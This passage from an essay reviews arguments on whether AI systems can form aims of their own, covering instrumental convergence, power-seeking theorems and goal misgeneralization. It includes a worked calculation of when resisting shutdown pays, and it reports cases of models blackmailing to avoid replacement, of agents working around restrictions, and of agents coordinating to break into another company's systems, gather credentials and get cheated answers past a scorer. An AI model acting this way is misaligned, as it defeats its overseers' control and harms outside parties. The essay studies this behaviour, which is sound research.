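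Strategy involves less tangible questions, such as what a society's goals are and what would make an enemy back down. Payne says AI is "a bit of a duffer when it comes to strategy, for now, at least".

Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review for the website War on the Rocks, concludes without the qualifier "for now" that AI cannot strategize. She bases this on three kinds of creativity that Payne takes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, as AlphaGo did. Combinatorial creativity puts familiar ideas together in new ways. Transformational creativity goes beyond the original rules, and Salisbury considers AI entirely incapable of it, pointing out that a chess program would be useless at Go.

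This part of the case fits the specialized programs of the time, but it applies poorly to current language models, which can move from chess to Go to the law of blockade in one conversation. Payne himself has since had such models play heads of government.

The division between tactics and strategy also conflates a lack of skill with a lack of motive. A machine could get better with practice at working out what an enemy intends, but it can't learn from practice what its own side should want, at least if it is supposed to be working for somebody else. It is easy to imagine a brilliant strategist with no aims of his own; management consultants, for example, are supposed to serve their clients' aims. Progress in AI therefore weakens Payne's doubts about skill, but not his point that somebody has to decide what the war is for.

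His three rules for a "warbot" show that he thinks that decision belongs to the commander. The warbot should kill only the people its commander wants it to kill, as humanely as possible. It should understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. It should protect the humans on its commander's side, at the cost of its own existence if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission. Each rule depends on aims the commander already has. The rule about intentions is the hardest to satisfy, because the commander's intentions change by the hour after the drone goes on show. Salisbury reads this rule as requiring the machine to check back with its commander while leaving it some freedom to adapt, and she reports that Payne admits a tension between the two.

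Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen (2023), two scholars of international relations at the University of Leicester, think that Payne credits machines with too much ability, even in tactics. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalizes from past cases, while command decisions in war depend on abduction, which looks for the best explanation of the case at hand. Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing. An officer who generalizes from past retreats may conclude that the army ran out of time to blow it up, while a warier one wonders whether the enemy wants him to cross. Hunter and Bowen say that one kind of logic cannot replace the other, so more data and computing power will not make machine learning capable of abduction.

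They also complain that Payne calls some aspects of war "less bounded" in one place but treats war as unbounded in another. This matters because a program that masters a board game relies on a fixed board and fixed rules. And they fault him for mentioning Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's proofs about the limits of mathematics without discussing undecidability, which means that for some types of question no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. They cite research on the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose rules can be used to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine the winner from every possible position.

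Undecidability is a weak objection to machines in particular, because people also play Magic and fight wars without an algorithm that covers every case. A machine does not need one either if it judges well in the cases that come up.

The objection about logic is stronger, but how a system learned is not enough to show what it can do. Language models learn by predicting text, which is about as inductive as training can be, yet they readily suggest that the bridge is a trap. Whether they are right often enough for a general to rely on them has to be tested. In any case, Hunter and Bowen's argument is about reasoning, not motives, and a system can have one without the other. A machine could recognize the trap and have no stake in who wins, just as a cornered animal can have everything at stake and understand very little.

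### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach a conclusion close to Payne's without relying on evolution. In a paper for Brookings (2020), they treat modern AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, which they define as using available data to fill in missing information. Recognizing a face, translating a sentence and choosing a move in Go are all predictions in this sense. Judgment is the separate task of deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

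The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

The same structure appears in war with higher stakes. Suppose a warship's computer estimates a probability p that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Let H be the harm if a hostile aircraft gets through and C the harm of shooting down a harmless one. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

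pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If the captain thinks shooting down an airliner would be as bad as being hit, he should fire once the probability of an attack passes 50 percent. If he thinks it would be nine times worse, he should wait until the probability passes 90 percent. At an estimate of 60 percent, he should therefore fire in the first case and hold in the second. Better radar would make the estimate more accurate, but it can't determine whether an airliner full of strangers matters as much as the ship or nine times more.

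Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that when AI makes prediction cheaper, the good data and clear judgment used with it become more valuable, just as cheap printers make ink a good business. An advertising company has plenty of data and a fairly clear idea of what it wants, but an army at war may lack both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organizations and constant controversy, and to make people more important in war.

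One can object that judgment can also be predicted, but a machine that predicts a captain's judgment still takes the captain as its standard. After watching him make a hundred decisions, the machine could estimate how he weighs airliners against ships. RLHF already uses a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Lindsay leaves the matter open, and a Georgia Tech article quotes him asking when judgment will be automated, or whether parts of it cannot be.

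*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) is more definite, stating that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment". Many of the obstacles it lists, including corrupted data, secrecy rules and politicized intelligence, also affect human analysts. They are reasons to distrust a machine's assessment of the facts, and they would remain even if everyone agreed on what to value.

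Goldfarb and Lindsay show that a prediction does not lead to a decision until something supplies the values. In war, people should supply them if the war is to serve people's purposes. This would be true even if a machine had strong desires of its own, since a government would not want it to fight for those. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that such a machine is impossible.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

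Another argument concerns the fear that clever machines will want to rule, as they often do in science fiction. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, cites HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, along with Skynet in *The Terminator* and the robot in *Ex Machina* that escapes its makers. All three belong to a tradition of stories about machines with a humanlike drive to survive.

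The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, thinks stories about machines seizing power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He attributes the existence of despots to circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate, and sees no reason why a machine should have them.

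The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, so it came with instincts for doing both. AI never went through natural selection and needed no survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

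Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. Nobody thinks the males are that much more intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun point to testosterone.

This is a good argument against the idea that ambition arrives automatically with intelligence, but it doesn't show that machines have no motives of any kind. Pinker describes motivation as a kind of feedback and control, and a thermostat has some of that. The argument also doesn't show that a machine will pursue the goal its makers intended, or that it will form no dangerous aims along the way. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that a sufficiently intelligent agent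 will work out that it needs to survive to achieve any goal.

Pinker's reassurance about timing is out of date. He wrote that AI was progressing so slowly that people would have plenty of time to test safeguards at every stage. Even if he is right about goals, it was easier not to worry when the machines were weak.

The appeal to natural selection also has a gap, because the fact that AI did not originate by evolving is no guarantee that it won't evolve later. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, examines whether natural selection could apply to AI. Selection requires only variation, inheritance and unequal success in being copied, and developers already keep the models that do well and build on them. They select mostly for usefulness, which might produce systems inclined to serve people, as sheepdogs are, rather than dominate them.

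Zador and LeCun don't think any of this makes military AI safe. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine a third world war in which armies of superintelligent robots fight under human command throughout.

### A body to keep alive

In the most demanding version of the case, nothing can matter to a machine unless it has something to lose. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask "whose goals?" A living thing has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within the range that allows life, a process called homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings reflect how well this is going. Hunger is unpleasant because running out of energy is dangerous. A computer that plays Go has no comparable condition to maintain, and losing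 does it no harm.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggest that machines might yet develop aims of their own. They propose building robots from soft materials and giving them the equivalent of homeostasis, so that the robots might acquire a source of motivation and begin to care about what they do.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a small version of this in software. Their network learned to recognize handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, which controls how strongly it adjusts itself after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals the network compared two simulated versions of itself on recent examples, one with the change and one without it, and kept the more accurate version. Misreading a digit could lead to a bad choice and make the network worse at learning afterward.

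The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two digits at random, so that a 0 might suddenly count as a 9. When swaps were rare, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. At the highest swap rate, about one every hundred digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept learning. The researchers did not compare the vulnerable network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, so one of those methods might have done as well with nothing at stake.

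Man and colleagues say that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game", but their network cannot lose by dying, as an animal can. With a ruinous learning rate, it would keep running and misread more digits. The researchers also chose the target it regulates, so its aim was designed from outside as much as any Go program's.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need much more in order to care about survival. It would need a body whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, with nothing guaranteed. A language model's output does nothing to keep the model in existence, and writing nonsense all day would leave it unchanged. Di Paolo imagines instead a robot that loses its skills when it doesn't practice them and overheats when it does, so that every task does it some harm. Survival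 would be this robot's most basic concern, not just a step toward a task people had assigned. He does consider such a machine conceivable.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, turn the idea into a framework for training AI. They call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never recover. Programs in ordinary training are not mortal, because their environment resets after each failure. A mortal agent, they argue, has reason to keep its future options open, and since others can help it do that, it may come to look after them too. They admit that agents sometimes gain in the short run by restricting others, though they expect this to backfire in many settings. War is a difficult case for their argument, because fighting a war consists largely of restricting the enemy's options.

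They also grant that even a simulated agent is slightly embodied, because the states that bring rewards change how it behaves. If embodiment comes in degrees, it is hard to say where having aims begins.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that intelligence needs motivation, meaning something that ranks outcomes as better or worse, but argues that motivation does not require a body at risk. It treats survival as just another difficult, long-running goal, so on this view a machine could get its motivation from a different one. Di Paolo would probably answer that pursuing a goal is different from caring about it. The difference may matter little to an opponent in a crisis, since a machine that defends a position relentlessly is equally hard to dislodge whether or not it cares. It matters more to the claim that machines have no aims of their own, because if ranking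 outcomes is enough for motivation, many machines already have it.

A machine that cared about its existence might make a poor soldier. Payne's rules require a warbot to sacrifice itself for the humans on its side, which is easier to ask of something with no stake in surviving. Di Paolo used to ask his students at the University of Sussex whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because they probably couldn't send it to Mars. It would tell them that the trip was too risky and that they should go instead.

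## The case that any goal produces further aims, with no evolved drives

Di Paolo's imaginary robot refuses the trip to Mars because it cares about surviving. A machine that did not care about surviving could still refuse if it had work to finish on Earth. AI researchers and philosophers make a general version of this argument, called instrumental convergence, that systems with very different final aims have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The argument applies even if people supplied the final aim and the machine has nothing like fear or pride.

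### The chess robot and the off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources that would help it play.

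The robot also has reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines a book-loving machine that an arsonist persuades to burn books. A future spent burning books is worse by the machine's current goal than one in which it does nothing, so it should guard against having that goal changed.

Omohundro also expects a machine that can improve itself to find and remove inconsistencies in its goals, and so end up behaving like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and run out of money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is less sure, arguing in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it expects nobody to exploit them.

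Bostrom gave the argument its usual form. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final aim, including counting the grains of sand on an island. But agents with a wide range of final aims would still have reason to preserve themselves, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it, and a machine could treat its own survival in the same way.

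A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Let p be the chance that a machine's aim succeeds if the machine stays on, and q the chance if someone switches it off. Let V be the value of success to the machine and c the cost of resisting. Resistance pays if

(p − q)V > c.

Suppose a government orders an AI system to keep a shipping lane open. The lane has a 90 percent chance of staying open with the system on and a 60 percent chance with it off, and success is worth 100 points to the system. Staying on is then worth 30 points, so the system has reason to resist shutdown unless resisting would lose it more than that. The calculation includes no term for fear. The reason to resist disappears if a human crew could do the job equally well, because the lane would be just as likely to stay open with the system off. It also disappears if the designers set a penalty of more than 30 points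 for disobeying a shutdown order.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun deny that intelligence brings a desire for dominance, and Bostrom agrees. He quotes a joke about old science fiction magazine covers, which showed insect-like aliens carrying off women as if the aliens shared the male readers' tastes. He disagrees with the three only about what follows, because he thinks a machine with no desire for power could still seek it as a means to another goal, just as a person who doesn't love money may still need a salary.

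The argument implies that machines would pursue interest, one of the motives Thucydides listed, and show the caution that another, fear, produces in people, though not all to the same degree. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so it may have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular machine. An agent facing rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry changes the argument. This is a large exception for strategy, which normally involves rivals.

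### Three outcomes behind one door

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. In a small version of the paper's setting, a machine has two actions. The first leads to outcome A, where the machine stays for good. The second leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there.

Nobody knows which outcomes the machine's reward function favors. Suppose each of the four gets a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Since the second action leads to every outcome except A, a machine that chooses optimally for long-run reward will take that action with probability 3/4. If 99 outcomes lay beyond the junction instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

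If A is shutdown, staying on is best under three-quarters of the possible reward functions, even though none of them includes a bonus for staying on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward at A is 1/2, while the best of B, C and D averages 3/4. The junction therefore gives the machine more power than A does. Power in this sense requires much less than power in the everyday sense, since the agent doesn't need to control anyone else.

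Their general result doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. If a machine's rewards are 10 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for the other three outcomes, it should shut down. But shutdown gets the 10 in only six of the 24 ways to assign those rewards to the four outcomes. Roughly, Turner and colleagues prove that if the options that one action leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first action as the second. They apply related results to Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on the game-over screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other end states, so most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

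The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The world must have a finite number of states, and the machine must always find the best course of action and look far enough ahead. A machine that counted only the reward from its next step would have no general reason to prefer the junction, because the junction's own reward is as likely to be low as high. "Most" means most reshufflings, each counted equally, but Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some reshufflings more likely than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted machines would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

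Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxed the assumption that a system always finds the best action, which no real system does. Their result requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the system from one outcome to another. It does not address which settings training tends to produce.

### What the critics accept

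In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concedes much to Bostrom. He asks what a superintelligence would probably do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a single choice between any two acts, random desires are as likely to favor one as the other. But he also finds three biases. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the machine leans toward acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it also leans toward keeping its present desires and toward acts that allow more choices later.

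The small case again illustrates the bias toward later choices. Gallow's machine can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will probably wait, because taking leads to only one prize and waiting can lead to any of the others. But the option that leaves more choices may not be the safer one. Suppose the machine can either end the game and survive for certain, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so a machine with random desires is more likely to play it than to choose certain survival.

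Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list, including survival and resources. He adds that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. If he had to choose a number up to a billion, he would be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably wouldn't say either. A world without people might give a machine fewer choices to make, because other agents keep forcing decisions on it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. A machine that drops its goal on Tuesday does not fail that goal then, because it no longer has it. One can reply that the machine still had the goal on Monday and could see the change coming, like a man who gives away his car keys before he gets drunk. This reply applies only to a machine that looks ahead and expects the change to affect what it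 achieves.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticized the theorems. He broadened his criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the shipping lane calculation, the usefulness of power corresponds to p − q, but whether an agent pursues it depends just as much on c.

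His cleverest objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can enter but never leave. In the small case, suppose shutdown consists of 97 different ways of counting sheep. Shutdown now accounts for 97 of the 100 outcomes, so the same reasoning makes it best 97 times in 100. If that result is sound, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if it seems silly, because any sensible machine would regard all the sheep as much the same, then counting outcomes was a poor guide in the first place. The objection seriously weakens the 3/4 figure, which depends on how somebody chose to divide the future into outcomes.

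Thorstad also argues that reshuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about that agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more reshufflings that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, as a machine's come from its training.

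Defenders have mostly responded by making weaker claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the incentive to remain in operation from what carrying out a goal requires. It assumes no distribution of goals, so it avoids Gallow's argument about random desires. It concedes that this yields "an incentive, not a prediction", because the size of the incentive is unknown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most aims. Tarsney thinks the claim may predict little about a typical agent, but is more informative about one with a real chance of near-absolute power.

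Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare power-seeking machines to states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. But states also hold back because their rivals can hurt them. If a machine had no equals, only its values would restrain it.

The remaining claim is that having a goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on, and usually some reason to gather useful resources. How strongly it acts on those reasons depends on everything else it values. This refutes the view that only evolved creatures could seek power, but it doesn't show that machines generally will.

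### When revenge becomes an aim

By the strict definition, a machine does not originate its instrumental aims. The machine with the Aswan assignment pursued the canal tolls only to pay for the dam. Payne can accept the whole argument so far, because he already allowed for "subordinate motivations" and somebody still had to choose the dam as the goal.

Omohundro mentions an exception that complicates this, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. A machine in a conflict might gain by changing its own goals so that it values retribution for its own sake, even when this harms it, and then showing its opponent the change. Without the change, its threats are hard to believe, because retaliating after the harm is done may gain it nothing. With the change, it would have a reason to retaliate anyway. Bostrom describes a similar case in which an agent makes keeping its promises a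 final aim so that others will trust it.

When the rival navy displays the government's captured drone, an unmodified system would accept the loss. A system that had given itself a desire for retribution would want to punish the navy and might endanger the shipping lane to do so. The rival would see it behaving much like a government with wounded pride.

Whether this machine has originated an aim depends on when one asks. At the moment of the change, the wish for revenge serves an aim the machine already held, so the wish doesn't meet the definition. Afterward the machine pursues revenge even when revenge harms the original aim, which is what makes the threat believable. It then has a final aim that nobody assigned. Bostrom gives the human parallel of people who decide to have a child before they particularly like children, expecting that they will come to love the child for its own sake.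 Few would deny that this love is their own just because they had reasons for letting it begin.

Pride may have a similar history. If anger at insults spread because it protected people's standing, natural selection gave humans a disposition that this machine would give itself by planning. The case remains hypothetical because it requires a machine that can rewrite its own goals and let an enemy inspect them, and Omohundro counts it among the "odd cases". But it shows how calculation could lead to something like honor without any evolved psychology.

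### Blackmail in a test and a break-in outside one

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 language models free access to an invented company's email. Many used blackmail or leaked secrets when the company planned to replace them or acted against their assigned goal. They did neither when both pressures were absent. This looks like instrumental convergence, since a model that is replaced can no longer pursue its goal.

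One variation, in which Anthropic told models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, fits less well. This makes p and q roughly equal and removes most of the instrumental reason to resist, yet some models still chose blackmail. They may have treated survival as an aim in itself, or they may have continued a familiar kind of story from human writing. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options. Its model Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test.

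Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking actions on real websites that nobody had intended, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This requires only the ability to choose a means to a goal, so a system that treats a restriction as an obstacle may have no separate interest in freedom or power.

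OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, AI agents that should have been working separately and offline coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. They also gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company, but they were looking for answers to their test.

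Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its assigned objective much further than the researchers intended. A skeptical blog post, *The first known runaway AI agent*, points out that the task was adversarial, since the instructions called for running commands on a target server. An agent that is ordered to break into one computer and then breaks into another has seriously exceeded its instructions, but it hasn't discovered hacking as a way to gain power. The models also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its public products.

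The difficulty of the tasks may partly explain why the agents went so far. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198. Many agents already had the required answer by cheating, but kept going because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the extra days of work could not have improved their scores.

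Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the evidence at OpenAI over six days. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes about 1,200 agents and a coordinated effort over several days to get the scorer to accept cheated answers. This is recognizable means-end reasoning, though it rested on a false belief. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators focused on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen signs of similar behavior as early as May.

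Another possible explanation is that the agents probed and tampered because such behavior had been rewarded before, which requires no reasoning about power. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Instrumental reasoning and learned habit can produce the same break-in, but they predict different behavior when probing is plainly useless. An agent that reasons should stop, while one acting from habit may continue.

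Some agents also adopted aims from other agents. One hesitated to run unauthorized code, then ran it after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". This behavior comes closest to an unassigned aim, and acquiring resources is on Bostrom's list. But one agent, while considering whether to help a peer, noted that helping would not benefit its own task, then reasoned that the group might find a generally useful method, so for that agent at least, helping was still a means to an end. Self-preservation is not among the four patterns of misbehavior that OpenAI identified.

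Thorstad asked an older model whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumors to speed up research, and it refused for good moral reasons. He takes such answers as a sign that language models understand human values too well to pursue a crude goal to the point of disaster. But during the July break-in, understanding that something was wrong did not reliably stop the agents from doing it. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then cited its goal as a reason to go on.

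Several agents called the hacking unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. They had the same test and message board as the agents that carried on, so a difficult goal and a chance to gain access did not by themselves determine what an agent did. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and software setup it uses in its public chatbot, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is consistent with Omohundro's claim about tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and it suggests that counteracting them is sometimes easier than his chess robot example implies. Such countermeasures are unlikely to be enough everywhere. METR, the research group that employs Wijk and Cotra, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped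 test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

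## The case that goals can be learned as well as evolved

Instrumental convergence concerns what a machine might do once it has a goal, but doesn't explain where the goal comes from. Payne argued in 2018 that people supply it by writing a reward function. But people write only the rule for scoring behavior. Training then strengthens whatever tendencies scored well, and those may not match the rule. Natural selection similarly favored whatever led people's ancestors to leave more descendants, yet most people care more about food, love and standing than about how many descendants they will have. If evolution can give a creature goals indirectly, perhaps training can do the same for a machine.

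### How a reward can evolve

Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, compares evolution with an engineer building an AI agent, though he warns that evolution has no purpose. The engineer can't list the right response to every situation, so the agent has to make its own decisions. An animal could not work out how each possible act would affect its reproduction, which would be far too demanding, so it needs a simpler guide, such as a taste for sweetness.

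Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise by separating two scores. Fitness, F, scores a whole lifetime, for example by counting meals. A reward function, r, scores each moment, and the agent learns to get more of that reward. An agent that learns from r in an environment e produces a life history h(r, e). The best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness across environments:

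r* = argmax_r E_e[F(h(r, e))]

Here E_e is the average over environments, and argmax_r is the r that makes this average largest. The agent learns only from r. Fitness is used to choose between reward functions, much as reproduction determines which tastes spread through a population.

In their foraging experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. When it opened a box containing food, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box then had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version the animal lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half. Singh and colleagues tried more than 54,000 reward functions, and this one did best:

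| State of the animal and boxes | Reward |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, anything else | −0.05 |

During the first half the animal could not eat, but opening a box briefly cut its penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, so it learned to open empty boxes. Someone who watched only this half might well have called it curious. When food arrived, the animal was ready to eat at close to its full rate, while animals whose reward depended only on eating had to start learning at that point.

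In a second experiment, fitness again depended only on eating, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The best reward functions included a small penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, the animal drank so often that it ate too little. Drinking improved fitness only by allowing the animal to eat, yet the animal was rewarded directly for relieving its thirst. Payne explains honor in the same way, arguing that esteem once helped people survive and reproduce and that people now want it for its own sake.

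Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that giving an agent goals different from its designer's can make up for the agent's limits. An animal with perfect foresight would not need to dislike thirst, because it could work out that it had to drink to eat.

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by having a computer try every candidate. They showed that the best reward can differ from fitness, but not that evolution would find it. Other researchers did let rewards evolve. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited a fixed network for judging whether their situation was good and a second network that learned to act on those judgments. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longer than populations that did only one. In 2019 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind described agents that played capture the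 flag in a video game. Each agent gave its own weight to events such as picking up a flag. The training procedure copied and altered the weights of agents that won more often, and the resulting teams beat strong human players.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents' whole lives. Agents that kept up their energy lived longer and had more offspring, which inherited their reward functions with small mutations. The population started with random reward functions and evolved a reward for food. Some agents also evolved a slight dislike of moving, which saves energy, while others evolved a strong liking for it, which could make them too active to forage efficiently. Even under selection for survival, an agent can evolve to seek something other than what it needs.

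### The runner that ignored the coin

Unlike the machine Payne described, the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did not faithfully try to maximize their reward function. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies skillfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

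They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end. It reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent unable to see coins would have, so it hadn't learned to ignore coins completely.

The problem was much smaller when just 2 percent of the training levels had coins in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. Designers can easily fix these mistakes when they know which two things training has failed to separate, but in a complicated world they may not know.

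*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) connects the problem to what training maximizes. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right misses that coin and averages 9.99 points, while an agent that looks for coins averages 10. Training for a high average does little to correct such a small loss. But the first agent's regret in the unusual level, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is the full 10 points. The paper proves that a method that minimizes the worst expected regret rules out this kind of failure, while approximately maximizing the average does not. Existing regret-based methods also did better in small simulated worlds but did not always reach the theoretical ideal.

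Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where it earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, not only as a means of opening chests.

Nobody assigned the agent the goal of collecting spare keys, and that goal served none of its other goals. On those two points, it meets the strict definition of originating an aim. It is doubtful whether the agent adopted the goal, since training produced it and the finished agent could not reconsider it, but people don't adopt a taste for sugar either.

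In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained 96 of them again with a different target. Afterward they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents chose fairly consistently, even when objects were unfamiliar. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing.

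Goals from the first round of training also survived the second. An agent still favored features of its old target even when the new target had none of them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new target's other features less, so the order of training mattered. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but language models also go through several rounds of training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that further training language models on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can produce bad behavior on many others.

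### Agents that set their own goals

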